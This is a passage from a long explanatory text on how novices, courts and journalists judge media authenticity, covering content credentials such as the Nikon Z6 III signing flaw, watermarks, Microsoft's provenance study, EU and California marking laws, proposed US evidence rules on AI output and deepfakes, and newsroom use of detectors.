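PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack used the Z6 III's multiple exposure mode to make it sign a picture taken by a different camera that had no certificate. He later got it to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy rather than a photograph of a screen, so it would not have had the flicker that helped expose the forgery in the murder story.

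The cryptography worked as designed. The hash matched, the signature was valid and the certificate was Nikon's. The mistake was to assume that the camera would sign only what its own sensor had recorded. How often a credential misleads people therefore depends on how often someone gets a trusted device to sign something false. That rate can't be calculated from the mathematics behind the 1 in 10^77 chance of an accidental match.

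Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, but this did not solve the whole problem:

- Photographers who had done nothing wrong lost their proof too, since Nikon told them that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid.
- Cameras that already held a certificate could go on signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service.
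- The available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so the pug still passed. When Horshack forced the tools to look, his pictures failed, as they should have.

According to heise online's *Photo news*, Nikon switched off its own verification service for all its cameras, while other sites, whose tools Nikon could not change, continued to accept the false pictures.

A novice who ran the standard check on the pug picture that September would have got the wrong answer without making any mistake. She could have learned the truth from a news report that Nikon had withdrawn its certificates, which anyone could look up, but she would have needed a reason to search for it. The report existed only because Horshack published what he found, whereas a forger would have kept quiet.

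### Watermarks and who can read them

An invisible watermark is harder to lose than a credential because it is part of the picture or sound itself and survives most ordinary processing. It is also less certain, because the software that reads watermarks estimates whether a pattern is present and can miss one or detect one that isn't there. Skilled attackers can remove watermarks, and someone who works out the method can add a company's mark to a file the company had nothing to do with.

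Young and colleagues distinguish watermarks by who can read them. Anyone can check a public watermark. For a restricted watermark, a company may share the detection tool with chosen partners, such as journalists. For a private one, it may let only its own staff use the tool. Secrecy improves security, because attackers with unlimited access to a detection tool can use its results to learn how to defeat the watermark.

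If only the company that placed a watermark can read it, novices have to ask the company and decide whether to believe the answer. The result is then testimony, like an examiner's verdict, and the company's interests matter just as a hired expert's do. An admission that its tool made a harmful fake deserves a good deal of weight, but "We found no watermark" deserves less, because that answer may suit the company.

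A company can reduce this reliance on its word by having the watermark carry an identification number that leads to a stored copy of the signed record. A viewer's software can then compare hashes even if the file has lost its own credential.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

In a study Microsoft published in February 2026, Young and colleagues examined how much signed records, watermarks and fingerprints could establish together. A fingerprint here is a hash that stays the same after small changes to a picture, so a company can search a database for near matches.

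They assumed that a company makes a file in its own secure data centre, signs it there, adds a watermark, and stores the record and the fingerprint. They listed 60 combinations of results that a later check might give, allowing for edits, attacks and software errors. In 20 of these, the checker could be highly confident that the file was the one the company had signed.

| Signed record attached to the file | Combinations | High confidence |
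|---|---|---|
| Matches the file | 16 | 16 |
| Present, but does not match the file | 22 | 2 |
| Missing | 22 | 2 |

In the four high-confidence cases where the file had no matching record attached, a watermark led to a matching stored record. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint.

The total of 20 out of 60, which The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls sobering, is not a success rate, because Young and colleagues worked out the combinations by reasoning and did not measure how often each occurs. An intact record settles the matter whatever the other two methods find. But most files now online were never signed, so checking them for a record would establish nothing.

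High confidence also requires an exact copy. If a social network removes the record and recompresses the picture, a watermark may still lead to the stored record, but the hashes will differ, so the result counts as low confidence. Young and colleagues want public tools to show only high-confidence results and to leave the rest to forensic investigators, who know how to interpret them.

Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, because its owner may be able to tamper with it. They recommend building protected hardware into cameras, and think the problem is easier to solve on phones than on personal computers. The strongest assurance is therefore available for pictures that a company's AI makes in a data centre. This is unwelcome for journalists, because readers mostly want assurance about photographs of real events. Microsoft sells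 cloud services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Nikon case supports it.

People can also manipulate these signals to make real pictures seem fake or fake ones seem real. In Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*, Jessica Young imagines a genuine photo of a stadium in which most of the crowd supports the home team. Someone trying to discredit the photo uses AI to make a trivial edit to one person in the corner. A tool correctly detects AI editing, and viewers who see only an "AI" label conclude that the crowd is fake. A forger with a stolen key could also make an AI picture pass as a photograph. The study recommends that checking sites show where the edits are and, if possible, what the original looked like. Viewers who see an AI label need to know what AI changed before they dismiss the picture.

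Farid, who did not take part in the study, thinks the proposals would make it significantly harder to deceive the public if the whole industry adopted them, though sophisticated attackers could still get around them. According to The Decoder, Microsoft has not made a binding commitment to follow them itself.

### What a missing credential means

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates support Content Credentials. Google's Pixel 10 phone and some Leica and Canon models can sign pictures. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates, adds trusted timestamps and checks a picture's history (Canon, 2026). But most files still have no credential, and the membership figure doesn't show how many pictures are signed.

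Files also lose their credentials easily. A screenshot does not carry over the record, and some social networks remove it during upload. Young and colleagues show how platforms differ, using one AI-made picture that had a credential. LinkedIn displayed the credential automatically. The examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube show an AI label that the uploader chose to add, and a forger would not add one.

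C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust a file without a credential, and adds that nobody should assume anything about a file's trustworthiness from the missing credential alone. Bayes' rule gives a more precise answer. Suppose 2% of genuine pictures of some kind reach viewers with a valid credential and no fakes do. A fake is then 1 / 0.98, or 1.02, times as likely as a genuine picture to lack a credential, so a missing credential raises a 10% chance of a fake to 10.2%.

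A missing credential is much stronger evidence of a fake if the supposed source nearly always signs its files. If 99% of an agency's genuine pictures have a credential on its own website, and a fake would never have one, a picture there without a credential is 100 times as likely to be missing it if fake than if genuine. An initial 10% chance that the picture is fake then rises to 92%. If the viewer instead finds the picture on a social network that removes 95% of credentials, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.05, and the chance of a fake stays between 10% and 11%. So a novice needs to know whether the source normally signs its files and whether a credential would still be attached by the time the file reached them.

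As credentials become more common, people may start to distrust every file without one. This would be unfair to someone who films police violence on an old phone, or who removes a credential because it could identify them. Young and colleagues expect this kind of scepticism to grow somewhat and want the industry to prepare for it.

### Marking duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on the output of their generative AI systems. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Deepfakes also need a clear label for viewers.

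The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. The Commission accepts that no single method is reliable enough, so the code calls for at least two in most cases, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). For pictures, sound and video, these are signed, timestamped metadata and an invisible watermark.

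California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state rewrote much of it on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. The act originally covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but it now covers almost any that the public can use in California. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label. They must still put a hidden disclosure in pictures, sound and video where technically feasible, including the company's name, the AI system, and the time of creation or alteration.

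Companies must also give the public a free tool for reading these disclosures, which partly answers the worry about watermarks that only their makers can read. California renamed this from an "AI detection tool" to a "disclosure verification tool", which is a better name because the tool only has to assess whether a file came from the company's own system.

The law requires disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues doubt that current technology can achieve this, because sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible watermarks.

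A 2025 amendment further requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to look for standard provenance data, show it to users and, where feasible, keep it attached. It also requires makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California to give users the option of adding such data from 1 January 2028. Young and colleagues warn that platforms could display ordinary photo metadata, which anyone can edit, next to signed records. Readers would then need to know which they were seeing.

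If platforms stop removing credentials, a missing credential will become more informative when a file's supposed source normally signs its files. But camera owners can still leave signing off, and people who make deceptive fakes can use open models that add no marks. The absence of an AI mark may therefore become fair evidence that a file did not come from a law-abiding company's tool, but not good evidence that a camera recorded it.

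## How courts decide whether to rely on a verdict

Most recordings that reach a court have no signed record, so somebody has to decide whether to believe them. In the United States, non-experts do this. The judge decides whether the jury may see a recording or hear an examiner, and the jury decides how much weight to give them. In a trial without a jury, the judge does both.

To have a recording admitted under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party needs only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the recording is what the party claims. The judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find the recording genuine, and need not personally believe that it is. In the burglary case, the homeowner could probably satisfy this rule by testifying that the doorbell camera was hers and that the clip shows her front door.

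An examiner's verdict has to meet a stricter test than the clip itself. Under Rule 702, the side offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes the threshold for authenticity as "significantly lower" than the one for reliability (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). So the jury could see the doorbell clip on the homeowner's word but never hear the defence's examiner, who thinks somebody altered it.

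### Legal versions of the novice's cues

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court rejected a forerunner of the lie detector because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which gave judges a longer list of factors to consider. Some states, including Washington, still use *Frye*. Both tests direct judges to cues that a novice might use.

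| Question for the judge | Cue | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Do specialists generally accept the method? (*Frye*, and one *Daubert* factor) | Agreement | The answer depends on who counts as a specialist |
| Has anyone tested it, and how often is it wrong? (*Daubert*) | Track record | The test files may have been easier than the disputed one |
| Have other specialists reviewed and published it? (*Daubert*) | Appraisal by experts | Reviewers may share the field's mistakes |
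| Do standards control how examiners use it? (*Daubert*) | Accreditation | A standard may set no maximum error rate |
| Is the witness qualified? (Rule 702) | Credentials | Training may predate current AI generators |

Rule 702 also requires the examiner to have applied the method reliably in this case, which is close to what PCAST calls validity as applied. The rule does not require the expert to be disinterested. Judges mostly leave the bias of hired experts to cross-examination and the jury.

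A judge still has to understand the answers. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges and found that only about 4% clearly understood what an error rate meant for scientific evidence. The survey is old, and a judge who cannot explain a term in an interview may understand it better once lawyers have argued about it. But *The Proficiency of Experts* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2018) found that judges typically accept credentials and experience in place of evidence that an expert performs well. Judges often refused requests to obtain or introduce an expert's test results, which may be the best cue a jury could have.

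### Brewer's argument that the choice is arbitrary

The legal scholar Scott Brewer argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that a non-expert judge or jury cannot reach a justified choice between scientific experts who disagree. He considers four ways of choosing:

1. They can assess the science themselves, but they lack the training.
2. They can apply general standards of reasoning, such as consistency. This may expose a muddled expert, but two experts can contradict each other without either being inconsistent.
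3. They can judge the experts' demeanour, but a sincere and confident expert may be wrong.
4. They can compare credentials, but each side can often find someone well qualified, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell which qualifications matter.

A jury may still pick the right expert, but Brewer objects that it has no adequate reason for its choice. He argues that courts should not take someone's money or liberty arbitrarily, a requirement he calls intellectual due process. His remedy is for one person to wear "two hats", with both the legal authority to decide and the scientific training to understand the dispute.

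One reply to Brewer, based on Goldman's account of indirect reasons, is that the juror in the burglary case can prefer the examiner with the original file and the better test results without relying on demeanour or credentials. Brewer could answer, as Levy does, that it takes expertise to decide how much these facts matter.

The law does not require jurors to decide which expert is right. If they cannot tell, they can ask whether the rest of the evidence satisfies the burden of proof. A juror who thinks a doorbell clip is 60% likely to be genuine should acquit if the prosecution's case depends on it. The juror needs much less justification to conclude that the prosecution has not proved its case than to conclude that the defence's examiner is right. This approach helps less in civil cases, where a slight preference for one expert can decide who wins.

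Brewer's remedy would also be hard to apply to recordings. A judge with a chemistry degree who rules on sensor noise is judging outside their expertise, which Ballantyne calls trespassing, and may be more confident than a judge who knows no science.

### Two judges and two sets of cues

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted video of a supposed witness. Risk & Insurance's *AI-Generated Evidence Reaches Courts, Judges Sound Alarm* recounts that Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed a monotone voice, a fuzzy face and repetitive twitching in one exhibit. She could compare it with authentic footage of the same person in another exhibit, and she also considered the files' metadata and the plaintiffs' explanations. In September 2025 she found that the plaintiffs had submitted fabricated video, and she dismissed the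 case. They asked her to reconsider, arguing that she had suspected AI without proving it, and she refused.

Kolakowski's conclusion was probably right, but copying her method would be risky. She started with visual faults such as twitching, which are weak evidence. Her comparison with authentic footage was stronger evidence because the footage showed how the person normally looked and spoke. A judge who relied on twitching alone would accept a smoother fake and might reject a genuine video damaged by a bad connection.

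In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a triple murder case in King County, Washington, the defence wanted to show jurors a phone video that a videographer had sharpened with AI software. The dispute was over whether the sharpened version still showed what the phone had recorded; nobody claimed that the whole video was fake. The prosecution's witness, a certified forensic video analyst, objected that the software had added detail. The sharpened version had about 16 times as many pixels as the original.

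Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the sharpened version of the video under *Frye*, mainly because the defence had not shown that forensic video analysts accepted the method. He also considered the videographer's lack of forensic training and the software's opaque way of predicting what should appear in the picture. The ruling did not affect the original video.

The outcome depended on which specialists counted as the relevant field. Video producers use such software routinely, so the defence could more easily have shown acceptance among them. But producers want a picture that looks good, whereas the jury needed one that showed what had happened. McCullough could see that difference without knowing how the software worked, so a novice could justify using expert agreement in this way.

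### Proposed Rule 707 on AI output

Suppose a paralegal runs the doorbell clip through a detector and prints a score of "92% fake". If an examiner relies on the score in her testimony, Rule 702 applies. If the paralegal simply presents the printout, it is unclear whether the rule does, and nobody in court can explain how the software produced the number.

Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. Its first version, quoted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, applied Rule 702's four reliability requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but exempted simple scientific instruments. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8-1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

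The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments on the proposed rule. Furman reports that most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem that needed a rule yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. That could happen if lawyers treated it as permission to do without an expert.

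The committee responded in May 2026 with a revised draft that covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general. The proponent would have to give the other side reasonable notice, show that the output is reliable and, ordinarily, provide an expert to explain how the system produced it. In "exceptional circumstances", a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

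Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. These questions suit detectors well, because good benchmark results did not carry over to the crisis videos that Liang and colleagues tested.

Admitting AI output without an expert also leaves the other side with nobody to cross-examine. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether a party could meaningfully test such evidence at trial. The draft note suggests that the opponent could offer contrary reports and data, and that judges should consider warning jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. Such a warning is a weak substitute for an error rate, because jurors still wouldn't know how much to discount the score.

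### Draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes

Rule 707 concerns output that everyone agrees came from AI. Draft Rule 901(c) would apply when one party says that generative AI fabricated the other party's evidence. It has two steps:

1. The party challenging the item must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated all or part of it. Merely calling it a deepfake is not enough.
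2. If the challenger succeeds, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

One sentence in Furman's report assigns the second burden to the "opponent", but the draft gives it to the proponent. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial.

The second step departs considerably from Rule 901. The homeowner's testimony about her camera would ordinarily no longer be enough, because someone who was present can sincerely mistake a good fake for a real recording. The judge would still decide only whether the jury sees the clip. A judge who thought there was a 40% chance that the clip was fake would admit it, and the defence could then argue to the jury that it was fabricated.

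The draft does not specify whether a detector score would satisfy the first step. If 2% of similar exhibits are fake, an exhibit that the detector in the earlier example labels "fake" has a 27% chance of being fake, and that chance rises to 67% if 10% are. A jury could reasonably find fabrication from the second figure but not from the first, and no one has measured what share of court exhibits are fake.

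*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes eight kinds of evidence that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, proposed listing as support for a challenge. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a gap in the record of who held the file, and the absence of the original, but not a detector score. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what people can see or hear in the recording. A lawyer could notice several of the others without forensic training.

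The main objection to the draft is that courts may not need it. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said a litigant had challenged a photo, video or recording as a deepfake. A majority still favoured a rule, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The survey is good evidence that such challenges are uncommon in federal court, but it doesn't measure how many fakes went unchallenged. It also left out state courts, which hear family disputes and most criminal cases.

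In May 2026 the committee decided to study both drafts further with technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. The experts met the committee in Boston on 15 October. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told members that she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Brinsa notes that Anderson works on provenance, so she knows the subject but also has a professional interest in the main alternative to detection. Hany Farid and V.S. Subrahmanian, who both develop detection methods, were also on the panel.

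As of 20 October, the committee had not approved Rule 901(c). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Meanwhile, judges have to apply Rules 901 and 702 as they are.

### How jurors use expert evidence

The present rules assume that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for trials to work, as the abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) points out. Experiments on unaided viewers and listeners give reason to doubt this, but they do not measure how accurate juries are, because jurors also hear witnesses and see other evidence.

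In *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016), Koehler, Schweitzer and colleagues found that an examiner's background and experience influenced mock jurors, while scientific testing of her method made little difference, even though testing is a better guide to how often examiners are right. Jurors can do better with more specific information. Mitchell and Garrett (2019) found that people gave a fingerprint match less weight when they learned that the examiner had performed poorly on proficiency tests.

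Both studies concern older forensic methods, and jurors may treat video differently because they can watch it themselves. The TRUE project at Swansea University, which studies trust in recordings made by ordinary people, has used a mock trial to examine how jurors handle these recordings. A mock trial is closer to a real case than an online quiz is, because jurors hear the recording's history and the arguments about it. Discussion may also change their answers, but jurors who influence one another may find it harder to correct a shared mistake.

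### If fakes become undetectable

*Deepest Fakes* (2026) argues that courts could cope even if no examiner or detector could recognise a fake, because they can rely on context and on each side testing the other's evidence. Courts have long dealt with forged letters and lying witnesses without a reliable test for either. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports Farid's point that when photographs were new, judges often asked for the negatives. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need, and Starling Lab (2026) reports that she still thinks so.

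Under similar Canadian guidance, judges should decide claims of fakery on the rest of the evidence, not on speculation (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police camera footage.

The argument is harder to accept for a defendant with no money. A landlord might produce a recording in which his tenant, Daniel, threatens to burn the building down, and testify that he recorded it at Daniel's door and recognises Daniel's voice. That testimony would probably be enough to authenticate the recording under Rule 901. Daniel might say that the landlord cloned his voice, but be unable to afford an examiner.

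If Daniel was at work that evening, his timesheet and colleagues may be enough to show that the recording is fake, without forensic analysis. If he was at home alone, as a careful forger would prefer, there may be little such evidence. The jury must then weigh the landlord's word against Daniel's, as it would without a recording. Trials can work on that basis, but only if jurors realise that when fakes can be undetectable, a recording is no more credible than the person who vouches for it. If they treat it as independent proof, they may wrongly find against Daniel.

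If fakes were undetectable, a rich defendant would gain nothing from hiring someone to analyse the sound, but he could still pay an investigator to find neighbours, obtain phone records and look into the landlord's past. So *Deepest Fakes* may be right that courts can manage without forensic detection, but its solution still favours people who can pay to gather context. At present, when examiners can catch some fakes, Daniel is at a disadvantage in both forensic analysis and gathering context.

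Some defendants can get an expert at public expense. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court required states to give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when his sanity was likely to be a significant issue. Courts differ on how far this extends to other experts, and they usually expect the defendant to show why he needs one. Daniel may be unable to explain what is wrong with the recording until an examiner has studied it. Draft Rule 901(c) could create the same problem, because he would need evidence of fabrication before the landlord's side had to prove anything more. Access to the original file and the phone would help him meet both requirements.

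The two sides may also never test the evidence. More than nine in ten federal convictions come from guilty pleas, and a grand jury can approve charges after hearing only the prosecution's evidence. Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment. Prosecutors later had the case dismissed. The fabrication became public in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nothing in the public record suggests that a forensic examination exposed it, and nobody has established that AI was involved.

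### England's presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed the requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical, and the courts went back to the older presumption.

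| Rule | Who must act first | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 901, now | Proponent shows that a jury could find the item genuine | Opponent may dispute it before the jury |
| Draft US Rule 901(c) | Opponent shows that a jury could find AI fabrication | Proponent must show that the item is more likely than not authentic |
| Revised draft US Rule 707 | Proponent shows that the AI output is reliable | Opponent may attack it at trial |
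| English presumption | Opponent produces evidence that the computer may have failed | Proponent must show that it was working |

The English presumption and draft Rule 901(c) both require a challenger to produce evidence first. This saves time when most computers work and most recordings are genuine, but it is unfair if the other side controls the evidence the challenger needs.

The Post Office cases show how much harm this can do. Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, reported money missing from local branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran those branches, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office. Many had heard that nobody else was having problems with Horizon, so they did not know that other people's complaints supported their own. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls.

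Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, did have a computer expert at her trial in 2010. He asked for data that might have revealed errors in Horizon, but did not get enough to investigate properly. The prosecution called a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system far better. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, after finding that the Post Office had failed to disclose evidence about Horizon's reliability. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the remaining Horizon convictions as a group. Paying for Daniel's examiner would also be of limited use if the landlord could withhold the phone.

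The UK Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed focusing on evidence generated by software and leaving out ordinary digital material such as text messages and photographs. A reform with that scope could require prosecutors to prove that a detector was reliable before using its score, but it would not require them to prove that a disputed photograph was genuine.

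## How journalists and their readers use verdicts

A newsroom cannot order someone to hand over a phone, as a court can, and it often has only hours, while a court can wait months for an examiner's report. A reporter is a novice when she asks an examiner about a video, but she becomes a source when she publishes the answer, and her readers have to decide whether to believe her.

### One clip in a newsroom

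Suppose five days before an election, an anonymous account posts a 20-second clip that seems to show a candidate for mayor taking an envelope of cash in a car park. Nadia, a reporter at the local paper, has until evening to find out whether it is genuine.

A journalist checking a video first looks for the earliest copy. She can use the browser extension InVID-WeVerify, which *FAccT-Checked* (2026) includes in its review of AI in journalism, to split the video into still images, then search the web for each one. If the same footage appeared three years ago with a different caption, she can see the problem herself. If she finds no earlier copy, she has learned little, because the search covers only what is public.

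Nadia then asks the uploader for the original file, and asks where they were standing and what else they filmed that day. She cannot check whether the uploader is honest, but she can check some of the answers, since someone who was there can often supply footage that nobody has posted. A refusal is weak evidence of a fake, because a genuine witness may be afraid of the candidate.

She can visit the car park to compare its lamp posts and painted lines with those in the clip, and use the shadows to work out the time of day. As with Netanyahu's café, a match would not rule out a pasted face, so she also asks where the candidate was that afternoon and whether anyone saw him.

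So far Nadia has relied mostly on ordinary reporting. She can also run a detector, but she cannot tell whether its score is right. She cannot safely rely on AI companies' own tools either. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven companies seemed to have no dedicated public tool, and that only one of the available tools recognised every test image made by its own company's generator. So when a company's tool finds nothing, the image may still have come from that company's generator.

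Finally, Nadia can ask outside examiners. She has to trust their analysis, but she can improve it by sending them the uploader's file instead of a copy from social media, and by not telling either examiner what the other thinks.

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes newsrooms combining evidence in a similar way, considering a detector score alongside the first post, the accounts that spread it, the metadata and independent evidence about the event. A reporter can sensibly start with the steps she can check herself, because they sometimes settle the question before she has to trust anyone. These steps may become less useful. Malachy Browne, who co-founded the visual investigations team at The New York Times, expects visual and audio verification to become "extremely challenging", according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times's Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*.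 A forger who can generate one convincing clip may soon also be able to generate the unposted footage that Nadia asks for.

### How WITNESS uses several experts

Most local papers do not know a forensic examiner. WITNESS, the human rights organisation that passed the Netanyahu video to three expert teams, launched its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 for journalists and fact-checkers in this position. They submit a suspicious file, outside specialists analyse it with their own tools and judgement, and WITNESS explains the findings in plain language, including anything that might have made the result unreliable. The investigative journalism network GIJN reported that the pilot drew on about 40 experts from research and business.

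In roughly the Force's first two years, 64% of its cases involved audio, 31% video and 5% images, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as studying metadata or tracing related accounts. The Force takes on "some of the most difficult deepfake cases", according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, so these tools probably fail less often on ordinary files, but reporters are most likely to need outside help with difficult ones.

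Poor copies cause many of the inconclusive results. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a clip that seemed to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks. Its resolution was too low for the Force's models to give a conclusive result. In another case, someone filmed a monitor that was playing security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on Tehran, which removed the metadata and hid the traces that detectors use. Many detectors also work mainly on faces, so they help little with footage of explosions and fires.

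An editor should not treat "inconclusive" as a mild warning that a clip is fake. If the copy is so poor that the experts would have reached no conclusion whether or not the clip was genuine, the result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's opinion of the clip.

Human experts can sometimes resolve a disagreement between tools. The Force received conflicting detector results on a photo of a Ukrainian soldier who seemed to be giving a Nazi salute. Its experts traced related accounts, looked for images in a similar style, ran further image analysis and concluded that the photo was authentic. Nadia could have followed some of that work herself. The caption was still false, because the soldier was balancing on prosthetic limbs, according to an Associated Press fact-check that WITNESS cites.

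### Real pictures that detectors call fake

In October 2023, the Israeli government posted a photo of what it said was the burned body of a baby killed in the Hamas attack. AI or Not, a free online detector, labelled the photo AI-generated, and people who accused the government of lying shared screenshots of the result. Hany Farid told 404 Media that he saw no sign of AI. The shadows were accurate, and the straight edges and small structures that image generators of the time often got wrong looked right. Readers who accepted this correction had to trust an expert over a tool they could run themselves. Farid's analysis could not establish who had died or how, so they still had to decide whether to believe the government about that.

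In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak describe journalists in Mexico who ran an original photo and a deepfake through several public detectors. The results conflicted, and one detector labeled the original as manipulated. The Force's specialists had better tools and correctly identified the fake. A reporter who has both versions of a picture may not need either kind of tool, because she can try to find out which was published first.

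Ordinary editing can also cause a false alarm. Wojciak and anlen describe a video used as evidence in a legal proceeding against protesters in Georgia. A detection tool flagged it as AI because somebody had blurred parts of it and circled an important detail in red. The Force's experts recognised these as routine edits. A reporter could have seen the circle, but without an expert she might not have known that it could affect the tool.

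### What TRIED asks of a detector

WITNESS used its cases to develop TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection, a benchmark for judging whether a detector is useful in practice. It has six requirements:

- The tool should work on the media people actually share, including compressed copies and noisy recordings.
- It should explain its result and its limits, and warn users when a file is unlike those it was trained on.
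- Its intended users should be able to afford and operate it, even with a poor internet connection.
- Its developers should train and test it on a range of languages, accents and skin colours.
- They should keep it up to date, tell users when they last updated it, and withdraw it once they stop maintaining it.
- It should fit into a wider investigation instead of offering a final answer.

These requirements give a reporter good questions to ask, and she can often check the answers. For example, she can find out when the developer last updated a tool without understanding how it works. But none of the six sets a minimum accuracy, so a tool could be transparent, cheap and up to date and still be wrong too often. The second requirement also carries a risk, because detailed explanations of how a detector works can help forgers evade it. For this reason, anlen and Wojciak recommend publishing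 general information about a detector's purpose and training instead of its code.

### How journalists use detectors under pressure

Before current video generators existed, researchers tested how journalists used a deepfake detector in a role-play exercise called Dungeons & Deepfakes. The University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists* (2024) describes how 24 US journalists worked through invented breaking news stories. They chose how to verify each video and could use DeFake, a detector the researchers had built for journalists.

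The journalists generally contacted their usual sources first and turned to the detector, DeFake, when they hit obstacles such as a lack of time. They were more thorough with videos that could have a large social or political effect. A few relied too much on DeFake, especially when its result matched their first impression. The researchers later ran the exercise with journalists in Bangladesh and again saw people trust the software too readily and favour results that confirmed what they already thought.

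The second habit is easy to mistake for sensible caution. Suppose Nadia thinks the car park clip is real. If she keeps checking only when the detector disagrees with her, she will miss any mistake it makes that supports her view. The exercise was too small to show how common the habit is, and nobody's reputation was at stake. Still, it suggests that newsrooms should decide which checks to make before anyone runs the detector.

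Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, studied readers who could inspect evidence as well as ask an AI. They gave 22 people a browser extension for checking statistical claims in a news article. Participants could ask for an automatic verdict, talk to a chatbot, search the underlying table or draw a chart. Some asked the AI first and then checked its answer, some examined the evidence first and then asked the AI, and some did both together. They trusted the AI more when several tools gave the same answer and less when its answers were inconsistent.

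Trusting an AI's answer is reasonable when a chart confirms it, because the reader can see the data. Two AI answers that agree are weaker evidence, since both may contain the same mistake. The participants mainly used charts to check the AI, but readers have no equally convenient way to check a suspicious video. The closest equivalent is evidence such as a photograph of the real location, which a newsroom can print beside a frame from the video.

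### How reporters choose experts

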